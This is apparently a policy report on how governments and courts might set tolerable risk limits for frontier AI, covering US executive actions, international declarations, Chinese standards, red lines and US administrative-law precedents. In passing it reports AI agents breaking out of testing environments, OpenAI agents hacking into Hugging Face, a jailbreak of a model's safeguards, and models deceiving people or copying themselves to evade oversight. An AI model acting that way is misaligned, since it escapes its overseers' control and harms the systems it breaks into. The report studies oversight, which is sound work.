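The directive seems to have been based on thin evidence. According to Sexton, another company found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks between Amazon's chief executive and officials triggered the crackdown. The government had not carried out a systematic evaluation or found that Fable 5 was riskier than other models.

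The administration had lifted the restrictions by 20 August, when Sexton's memo appeared, so they lasted less than ten weeks. It did not explain why or say what had made the model safe.

A jailbreak alone does not show that a model is too dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack and the jailbreak raises each person's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The yearly chance of a successful attack rises from about 1% to nearly 10%. If the government had published a limit of 2%, it could explain why it had stopped the model, and the developer would know how far a fix had to reduce the risk. Without a published limit, neither side can say when the restriction should end.

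### Are releases "regularly" prevented?

In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, claimed that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The blueprint gives no examples, but ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* names two, both from June: the restriction on Anthropic's models and the administration's request that OpenAI temporarily withhold GPT-5.6. ARI does not say how long OpenAI waited or what evidence prompted the request.

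Two cases in one month are too few to justify the word "regularly". In the Anthropic case, customers were already using the models, so it was not strictly a prevented release. There may have been other cases, since a developer that quietly delayed a model during a confidential review would have little reason to announce it, but ARI gives no evidence of any.

"Unspecified criteria" is a fair description. The government did not publish a standard in either case, and the framework it wrote afterwards is secret.

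The administration describes its approach as cooperation. In the June order, it promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and criticises burdensome regulation. In September Trump praised developers' "tremendous self-policing", said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and named the Justice Department, FBI and CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. This description fits the voluntary reviews but not the export directive. The directive also makes requests harder to refuse. OpenAI may have had the legal right to release GPT-5.6 on schedule, but developers now know that officials can follow a request with an order.

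### The Joint Commitment and the auditors

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published an agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models hacking into systems, to bring in independent auditors, and to have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as "a start". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

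Cato viewed this agreement more favourably than the August framework. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path towards an industry standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Both arrangements are voluntary, but the public can read the Joint Commitment. It would still allow Developer A, from the earlier example, to accept its 1% yearly chance of 60 deaths, as long as the developer had the promised controls and audits.

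In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) to advise on AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that should end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). That report could propose a risk tolerance, though the announcement didn't require one.

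On 3 December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on dates for the September promises. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its board committee's review. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

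Companies could therefore hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit. Each company will write its own standards, so the audits will have the same gap as those in Illinois.

| Action in 2026 | Legal power used | Could the developer refuse? | Stated limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | None; the developer agrees to it | Yes | None |
| June order and August framework | A presidential order to agencies, not to developers | Yes | None; a classified cyber threshold selects models for review |
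| Directive to Anthropic | Export controls | No | None |
| Request to OpenAI | None that ARI identifies | Yes, but at the risk of an order | None |
| Joint Commitment | None | Yes | None |
| SI Force deadlines | None | Yes | None; each company sets internal standards |

### What an unpublished limit costs, and what secrecy gains

A developer plans its safeguards months before a release. If it knew that officials would accept a yearly risk of one in 10,000 but not one in 1,000, it could decide how much to spend on safeguards and when to delay the release. Under the current approach it has to guess, and a company that guesses wrong may suddenly lose its customers.

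Unequal treatment is also hard to detect without a published limit. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's but the government's response was vastly different. Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War earlier in the year, and Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish it. That suspicion is unproven, and the two models may have differed in ways outsiders cannot see. But the administration cannot easily dispel it without showing that it applied the same limit to both.

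Decisions are also harder to review without a published limit. A court or congressional committee can ask whether officials followed the required procedure, but it cannot tell whether they applied their own standard correctly if it doesn't know the standard. The June order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer could not use it to demand consistent treatment.

The arguments for the current approach are speed and secrecy. The order is meant to get the best and most secure technology "deployed rapidly", and officials acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak without waiting for a rule. Sexton, though critical, concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Officials can also use classified information, such as which foreign groups are trying to attack power grids. If they published their cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them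 and attackers could learn what the government fears most.

These are good reasons to keep the tests secret and to have an emergency power, but weaker reasons to keep the risk tolerance secret. Publishing a limit such as "no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills 50 people" would reveal nothing about intelligence sources. A government could publish the limit once, keep its tests and threat estimates classified, and still decide each case in days. Its risk estimate might be wrong, but a court or committee with security clearance could at least compare the estimate with the limit.

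### Mandatory vetting and ARI's blueprint

Sexton instead proposes a compulsory review before any frontier model reaches the public. CAISI or government-licensed private verifiers could run it. Officials would consult intelligence agencies, explain decisions as openly as practicable, and make any decision to block or release a model temporary and as reversible as possible. CAISI would need at least $100 million a year.

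Sexton rejects the complaint that compulsory vetting would give the government a veto over releases, because that "is already the status quo". Compulsory vetting would put every developer through the same process and stop companies from walking away. But Sexton wants reviewers to answer "Is this model safe to release?", and the memo does not define how much risk counts as safe, so a mandatory process would fix only part of the problem Sexton describes.

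ARI's blueprint goes further towards a standard. It would apply to developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend $100 million a year on training. Each would publish a safety framework covering weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle, and government examiners would test whether each developer met them. Private verifiers could later help check that developers follow their frameworks, but only the government could judge whether a framework was good enough. Each developer would also report every quarter how much of its AI research it had automated.

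The blueprint's emergency power has stricter conditions than the one in July's FRONTIER Act. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this rule, the 12 June directive would have expired on 15 June unless officials had gone to court and defended their evidence.

ARI would also forbid the regulator from lowering the public's margin of safety from one cycle to the next. This would stop developers from weakening their commitments, but the blueprint sets thresholds for model behaviour or test results, which can improve while total risk rises. Suppose a standard lets a model answer one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the next cycle tightens it to one in 2,000. If dangerous requests meanwhile grow from 1,000 to 4,000 a year, the model will give two dangerous answers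 a year instead of one. The regulator would need a limit on yearly risk to notice that the public was less safe despite the stricter standard.

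## Have governments agreed on common limits?

Governments have not agreed on common limits. In May 2024 ministers from 27 countries promised to work out when the risk from a frontier model becomes severe, and hoped to have proposals within nine months. The declarations since then mostly concern testing, incident reports and human control, and none states how likely a catastrophe can be before the risk is unacceptable.

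### What ministers promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul, ministers from countries including the United States and Britain signed a statement with the EU, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risk "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

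They named two kinds of model that might cross such a threshold. One could meaningfully help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons. The other could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". That was generous, since the ministers had only stated a plan and an ambition. Their threshold also applied to risk before safeguards, so it would not limit the risk remaining after a developer added them.

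Sixteen companies made a promise in Seoul that comes closer to a tolerance. According to a UK government press release, each would publish a safety framework stating when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep a model's risk below its threshold, it would not develop or release the model. Each company would choose its own threshold, with advice from its home government as appropriate. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

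China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Chinese developer Zhipu.ai did sign the companies' commitments.

### Paris, nine months later

At the Paris summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a workshop on thresholds with experts from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI, the EU AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. The workshop was not a negotiation between states, and the OECD's account of it reports no agreed threshold. The account also notes that people did not share definitions of the different types of threshold.

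Developers had come closest to a consensus. Their frameworks mostly covered the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Some participants warned that this could be groupthink. Others doubted that one standard would suit all three, since cybercrime is an established problem and autonomous AI is new. The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

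CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations for the Paris summit, had suggested an easier first step, in which governments would adopt interim thresholds described in words, such as a model's ability to help make biological agents, copy itself or alter its own code. Experts would turn these into numbers later. Regulators in radiology and food safety have also relied on expert consensus when they lacked data. Each country would create its own regulator to apply the common standards, much as countries do with guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries could also accept one another's findings that a model was low-risk.

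The summit did not adopt these thresholds. They were capability thresholds, so governments could have accepted them without agreeing on what probability of disaster to tolerate. The difficulty of choosing a number therefore cannot fully explain the lack of progress.

CFG also presents internationally defined risk thresholds as normal in other dangerous industries. Many technical standards are defined internationally, but countries still tolerate very different risks. Hong Kong's limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people near a hazardous site is a thousand times looser than the Dutch guideline.

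### The declarations of autumn 2026

Leaders returned to the subject after AI agents broke out of testing environments in the summer. On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of about 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They asked for compulsory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders did not propose where to set those thresholds. The United States abstained, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026).

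On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, published test results and faster warnings about incidents. The text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), requires companies to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each country would keep its own standards. The word "recognized" also leaves room for a government to ratify standards that developers wrote.

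Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that now admits no outside evaluators could probably claim to comply. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, but they did not agree on when they would do so.

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain and Japan signed soon after. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was weak.

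Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risk "within the next year". He wanted it to be "principles-based", with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. He did not specify whether a baseline would be a maximum risk or a minimum list of tests. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

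Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported in November that Britain wants to take international AI rules to the G20, which it chairs in 2027. Andy Burnham called the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact in a 30 November announcement from the UK Prime Minister's Office. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China, both missing from the Paris Call, belong to the G20, so they could join the Compact, though they could also weaken it.

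The United States and China also talk directly. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China said AI should stay "always under human control". Without a joint text, nobody can check whether the two governments mean the same thing.

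| Initiative | Tolerated likelihood of harm | Prohibited outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | None | None | Identify thresholds by February 2025 |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None | Loss of human control, undefined | Testing, incident reports, perhaps a new institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | None | Common evaluation framework, shared results, alerts |
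| UN call, November 2026 | None | None for frontier models in general | A global framework within a year |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | None announced | Loss of human control, undefined | Disclosure and independent checks |
| US–China talks, November 2026 | None | Loss of human control, in China's account | "Guardrails" without details |

### Who defines unacceptable risk in China?

In China, the state decides what AI services may not produce, a standards committee sets the pass marks, and developers have set their own limits for catastrophic risk.

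Chinese rules that took effect in 2023 require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with regulators if their generative AI services could influence public opinion. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published detailed requirements in 2024. A service must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

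Chinese officials have set a numerical limit, which American and European officials have not. But TC260 wrote it mainly for content such as political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. A service could answer one forbidden question in 20 and still pass, which would be a reckless standard for questions about designing a pathogen. The committee also told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers.

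TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers loss of control and other extreme risks. It lists countermeasures but does not state a tolerated likelihood for these risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025 by publishing a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. That framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

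For catastrophic risk, China's arrangement resembles the Western one more than its reputation for strict control suggests. But Chinese regulators already decide whether many services may be released to the public, so they could enforce a limit fairly easily if the government chose one.

### The case for a common limit

Harm from AI crosses borders, and a government that counts only harm to its own citizens will tend to require too few safeguards. Suppose an attack made possible by Developer A's model could harm people anywhere in the world. In the earlier example, the expected harm was $6 million a year, and safeguards costing $2 million would prevent nearly all of it. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so its share of the harm would be about $240,000. If Washington ignored foreign deaths, it would have no reason to require the safeguards, although they would prevent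 harm worth about three times their cost. Attackers may prefer American targets, but they would have to choose them about a third of the time for the safeguards to prevent enough harm in the United States to cover their cost.

A common limit would also give countries that build no frontier models some say in the level of risk. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres described AI's deployment as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent".

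Another worry is that developers would move to whichever country had the loosest limit. This is less of a concern where the limit applies to sales, as in the EU's AI Act, because a company cannot avoid it by moving its offices. Macron has proposed making market access conditional on accepting the Paris Call's principles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted the power to cut off a frontier model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale".

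Control over market access protects large economies better than small ones. A developer could leave Barbados, and Mottley's switch would not stop someone elsewhere from using the same model to start an epidemic that spread to the island.

### Why countries would choose different limits

The main obstacle to common limits is that countries value AI's benefits differently. Two countries of equal size might face the same danger from an engineered epidemic, but one hosts the developers and values their models at $200 billion a year, while the other buys access and values it at $20 billion. If both required benefits to outweigh risk, the host would accept ten times as much risk as the buyer.

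*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes European and Canadian leaders who see Washington as unwilling to address the risks of AI, which drives American growth. In it, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, says he heard Trump treat victory over China as the only thing that mattered.

Not all countries without AI developers want strict limits either. The leaders who signed September's call asked for oversight that would not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A government that hopes AI will do the work of doctors and teachers it cannot afford might reasonably accept more risk than a rich one.

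Governments that agreed on a total acceptable risk would still have to divide it among countries. Suppose they applied Britain's one-in-5,000 limit for an industrial site to all the world's developers combined. If they divided it by population, American developers would together get about one in 125,000. Developer B, the careful one, has a risk of one in 100,000, which alone exceeds that share. Dividing it by revenue would give most of the allowance to the United States and China, which other countries would be unlikely to accept.

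### Red lines

A red line forbids an outcome or behaviour instead of capping its probability, which avoids the argument about benefits. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December 2026.

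Governments can agree on a red line when none of them expects to gain from crossing it. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants every nuclear power to accept that principle. He also supports a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control, which is harder to achieve because some armed forces would gain from having them.

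A red line drawn at catastrophe would come too late, since officials could only punish the breach after people had died. Those who propose red lines for frontier AI therefore tend to draw them at earlier warning signs, such as self-copying. They must then choose whether to ban the ability to self-copy or only the act. Banning the ability might cover most of the market, because many useful programming agents could probably copy files and start servers, but banning only the act would allow a model that could copy itself and had not yet tried.

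Officials would also have to choose how much evidence of compliance to require, and in doing so they would set a tolerated likelihood of breaches, even under an absolute ban. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and its model never tries to copy itself. If the tests resemble real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the model would try less than about once in 1,000 tasks. Over 10 million tasks a year, that could still mean thousands of attempts. To rule out more than one attempt a year on average with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30 million tests without an attempt.

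Governments would also need to agree on the consequences of crossing a limit. If there had been a red line against unauthorised hacking, OpenAI's agents would have crossed it when they broke into Hugging Face in July. Governments would then have had to decide whether OpenAI should report the breach, retrain the model or withdraw it, and which country had the authority to require it.

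## How far may a US agency go in fixing an acceptable risk?

A US agency has wide latitude to fix an acceptable risk if Congress has clearly told it to set a limit. Federal courts have thrown out several important risk limits, mostly because the agency skipped a step its statute required and seldom because the judges disagreed with the level it chose. An agency that set a risk tolerance for frontier AI would have to take the same steps, and the companies it regulated could afford to challenge it on every one.

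Suppose that, under a new federal law, an official adopted Britain's limit for a major industrial site and required each developer to keep the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people below one in 5,000. Developer A, whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing 60 deaths, would be far above the limit and would sue.

### Is the risk significant?

A's lawyers would probably start with a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents that can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut its limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA presumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical is safe, so it set the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve, without estimating how many lives this would save.

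The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Four of the five justices in the majority reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk, so OSHA had to find such a risk before it could regulate. Three of them wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

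The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and the justices left the agency to choose a point between them, but OSHA lost because it did not choose one. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career that is about one death per 2,000 workers, fairly close to the justices' example of a significant risk. OSHA could have adopted the estimate and argued that the deaths were worth preventing. Instead it rejected the estimate and insisted that nobody could quantify the benefit precisely, so the Court had no finding to uphold.

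An AI agency that estimated A's risk at 1% a year would avoid that mistake, but it could still lose in court over how the risk is measured. If A's victims were Americans chosen at random, each American's chance of being one of them over a 70-year life would be about one in 8 million, which is much nearer to the risk from the chlorinated water than to the risk from the petrol vapour. The agency would have to persuade the court to consider the probability of the disaster instead of the danger to each person. The FRONTIER Act that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would help, because it defines catastrophic risk by how many people a single incident could harm.

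The same three justices put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. This could be a problem for an AI regulator. In the earlier example of an uncertain estimate, the developer's mean risk was five times the limit, but the true risk had only about a one-in-five chance of exceeding the limit. A judge who took "more likely than not" literally would rule for the developer.

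The U.S. Supreme Court opinion allows OSHA to use cautious assumptions that err towards overprotection, if a body of reputable scientific thought supports them. Experts disagree so widely about loss of control that an agency could find reputable support for quite pessimistic assumptions. Congress could also make companies prove that their products are safe, as it has for some toxic substances. A licensing law such as Schiff's MONITOR Act could do this for AI, since a developer that did not prove this would not get a licence.

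### What "safe" commits an agency to

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, faced a similar omission in 1987. The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect public health from hazardous pollutants with "an ample margin of safety". EPA had set its limit for vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make plastic, at the level the best available technology could achieve, without saying how much risk remained.

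In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, usually called the Vinyl Chloride case, the judges asked EPA's lawyer about a pollutant that was certain to do harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer replied that EPA could set the limit at 99 if going lower would cost far too much. The court sent the rule back and required two steps:

1. The agency decides what level of risk is acceptable, looking only at health. "Safe" does not mean free of risk, and the agency may act on uncertain evidence. But if it cannot find any acceptable level, it must set the limit at zero.
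2. The agency may then set the limit lower still, to allow for what scientists don't know. Only here may it consider cost and technology.

An AI law that used the word "safe" would probably put an agency in the same position. A rule that only told developers to use the best safeguards available would repeat EPA's mistake, because the agency would not have decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The zero rule might matter more, because nobody can reliably estimate the risk of losing control of an AI system. A cautious official might be unable to call any level of that risk acceptable, and the law would then require a ban. Congress should use the word "safe" only if it would accept a ban.

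EPA gave its answer two years later in EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), a set of rules on benzene. It had offered the public four ways of judging acceptable risk:

- a limit of one cancer case a year in total
- a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the lifetime risk of the most exposed person
- the same limit at one in a million
- a case-by-case judgement using all the health evidence.

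EPA generally presumes that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable for someone who breathes the most polluted air near a plant for 70 years. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million.

EPA chose the first figure, 1 in 10,000, without using a formula. It surveyed existing risks, found lifetime chances of premature death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and concluded that no single factor determines what is acceptable. The figure fell within that range and matched many of EPA's past decisions. The agency refused to treat it as "a rigid line" because risk estimates are less precise than a numerical limit. EPA required no further controls at one group of chemical plants. The most exposed neighbour had a risk of 2 in 100,000, the plants together caused about one cancer case every 300 years, and the next improvement would have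 cost $200,000 a year to cut emissions by less than 1%.

An AI agency could copy EPA's method but not its numbers. Developer A's risk of one in 8 million per American over a lifetime is well below even the stricter benchmark, and its 0.6 expected deaths a year would fall within the limit of one case a year that EPA considered. Developer A would therefore pass every test even though its risk of a large accident is 50 times the British limit. EPA did accept, however, that a low risk to each person may still be unacceptable if very many people are exposed.

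In 1990 Congress reorganised this part of the Clean Air Act so that EPA sets technology standards first and later assesses the risk that remains. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Organic Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2006), a proposal for chemical manufacturers, describes this process. Under the amended Act, EPA must set a further standard if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is still one in a million or more. But the D.C. Circuit held in 2008 that the further standard does not have to bring the risk below one in a million. A figure in a statute may therefore be only a trigger for review unless Congress makes it a ceiling.

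### May the agency weigh the cost?

How far an agency may go depends on the words Congress uses. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule under which it would generally order upgrades to existing reactors only if the gain in safety justified the expense. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) because the Commission's explanation would have let cost influence what counted as adequate. The Commission must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it regardless of cost. When it orders safety measures beyond that level, it may give costs as much weight as it chooses.

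The Supreme Court took the same approach to outdoor air quality in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001). The Clean Air Act requires standards "requisite to protect the public health", and the Court held that EPA may not consider cost in setting them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it would not grant such an important power in vague wording.

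The NRC rewrote its rule in 1988 to keep cost out of the definition of adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that the agency needed objective criteria to separate adequate protection from extra safety measures. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revised rule without requiring such criteria. An agency can therefore enforce a minimum level of safety that it has never quantified, although a company may not know what the minimum is until the agency applies it.

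If an AI law required "adequate protection", Developer A could not defend its 1% risk by pointing out that better safeguards cost $2 million a year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require officials to consider a model's benefits. A flat limit of one in 5,000 would be hard to defend under that bill because it would reject some models whose benefits plainly outweighed their risks.

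The official might get partway to a fixed limit with a presumption like EPA's. It could require verifiers to fail any model with a risk above one in 5,000 unless the developer showed, on pessimistic assumptions, that the benefits still outweighed the risk. This would keep the bill's test and make the developer produce the evidence. A court might still decide that the bill doesn't let the official shift the burden this way.

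### Can Congress leave the number to an agency?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and Congress may let an agency fill in the details only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. A law that told an official to choose an acceptable risk of catastrophe could be challenged under this rule, but the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935.

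In the benzene case, the Court came close to striking down a third statute for delegating too much power. Four justices warned that the law "might be unconstitutional" if it let OSHA regulate without finding a significant risk. Justice William Rehnquist would have struck down the relevant provision because it did not specify how safe a workplace had to be when complete safety was out of reach. His view did not prevail, and in *Whitman* the Court said that it had never required a statute to define how much of a harm is too much.

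The U.S. Supreme Court rejected another challenge to broad delegation in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies must contribute to a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute tells the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount, and the challengers argued that Congress had to state a maximum or a rate. Six justices disagreed. They read "sufficient" as barring the agency from collecting much more or much less than the programmes need, and they found that the statute describes what the programmes are for.

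Justice Elena Kagan's opinion also explains why a numeric limit can be a poor safeguard. A law letting the FCC collect anything up to $5 trillion would have satisfied the challengers but left the agency free to do almost as it pleased. An AI law could have the same defect if Congress told an official to choose any tolerance between one in ten and one in a billion. An instruction to keep the risk of a mass-casualty incident no higher than the risk from existing nuclear plants would guide the official much better, even though it contains no number.

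The FRONTIER Act would probably survive a nondelegation challenge, since it requires officials to compare the probability and size of a model's benefits and risks. A bare instruction to ensure "acceptable" risk would be more vulnerable. According to *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund*, a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the 2025 opinion repeats that the discretion Congress may grant "varies according to the scope of the power". Deciding how much catastrophic risk a whole industry may run is a broad power. Three justices dissented in the FCC case, so Congress would be prudent to say which harms count, over what period, and whether benefits matter.

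### Can a private verifier decide?

A related rule stops Congress from handing public power to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a new law under which private boards proposed coal prices to a government agency, which could approve, reject or change them.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same distinction to the FCC, which relies on a private company to estimate how much the subsidies will cost. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the estimates almost automatically. The majority replied that it does not matter how often the agency disagrees, as long as the private body's recommendations cannot take effect without the agency's consent.

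If the Frontier Model Forum proposed a risk tolerance and an agency formally adopted it, the arrangement would resemble the coal boards of 1940 and would probably be constitutional, even if the agency changed nothing. The agency would still have to explain its choice.

The July bill's use of private assessors, called IVOs, is fairly safe legally, because their findings mostly lead to publication and replies and cannot take a model off the market. It would be harder to defend if Congress or an agency made an IVO's approval a condition of release. A private firm would then decide how much risk the public must bear, and a developer it rejected could claim that a private party was governing it.

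Congress could deal with that claim by letting the developer appeal to an official who would review the case afresh, as the FCC does. Settling the value judgements in advance would also help. The Court noted that the FCC's private company "may not make policy", and an IVO would be making important policy if it chose for itself whether 10,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than 10,000 separate deaths.

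### Who decides what the words mean?

The Notice & Comment blog on administrative law suggests that the justices kept the intelligible-principle test because they had already limited agencies by ending judges' deference to agencies' readings of statutes and by requiring clear authority for major decisions.

Until 2024, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled it, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Suppose the Commerce Department decided that a steady 1% yearly chance of 60 deaths was an "imminent catastrophic risk" under the FRONTIER Act. A judge who found the phrase ambiguous might have had to accept that reading before 2024, but could now consider it and reject it.

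Agencies would find it harder to win some older cases today. In the Vinyl Chloride case, the D.C. Circuit found that the Clean Air Act did not clearly allow or forbid EPA to consider cost, and it let EPA do so under the second step of *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* left past decisions that relied on *Chevron* in place but overruled *Chevron* itself, so a new AI agency could not expect the same deference.

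Congress can still give an agency discretion. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court mentioned words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" as signs that it has done so, and a court then checks only whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly. Congress could write into an AI law that a risk is unacceptable "as determined by the Under Secretary", which would probably help a risk tolerance survive a court challenge more than a page of technical definitions would.

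A general rulemaking power is a weaker basis for setting a risk limit. The June draft of the federal bill, like the July version, did not clearly say what would happen to a developer with inadequate safeguards. CAISI might have filled the gap by regulation, but Bullock warned that courts have been sceptical of such broad readings of rulemaking power, and recommended putting the enforcement power in the statute. The July bill also allows "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the verification system. A numerical risk ceiling based on that clause would be vulnerable to challenge under the principle that Congress does not hide major powers in minor provisions ("elephants in mouseholes").

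### Old laws and new powers

Judges are especially sceptical when an agency claims a large new power under an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to cut carbon emissions by shifting electricity production from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. It applied the major questions doctrine, holding that a decision of such economic and political importance needed clear authorisation from Congress, which the Clean Air Act did not provide. In February 2026 the Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute. The government could therefore lose such a case even if the court did not apply the doctrine.

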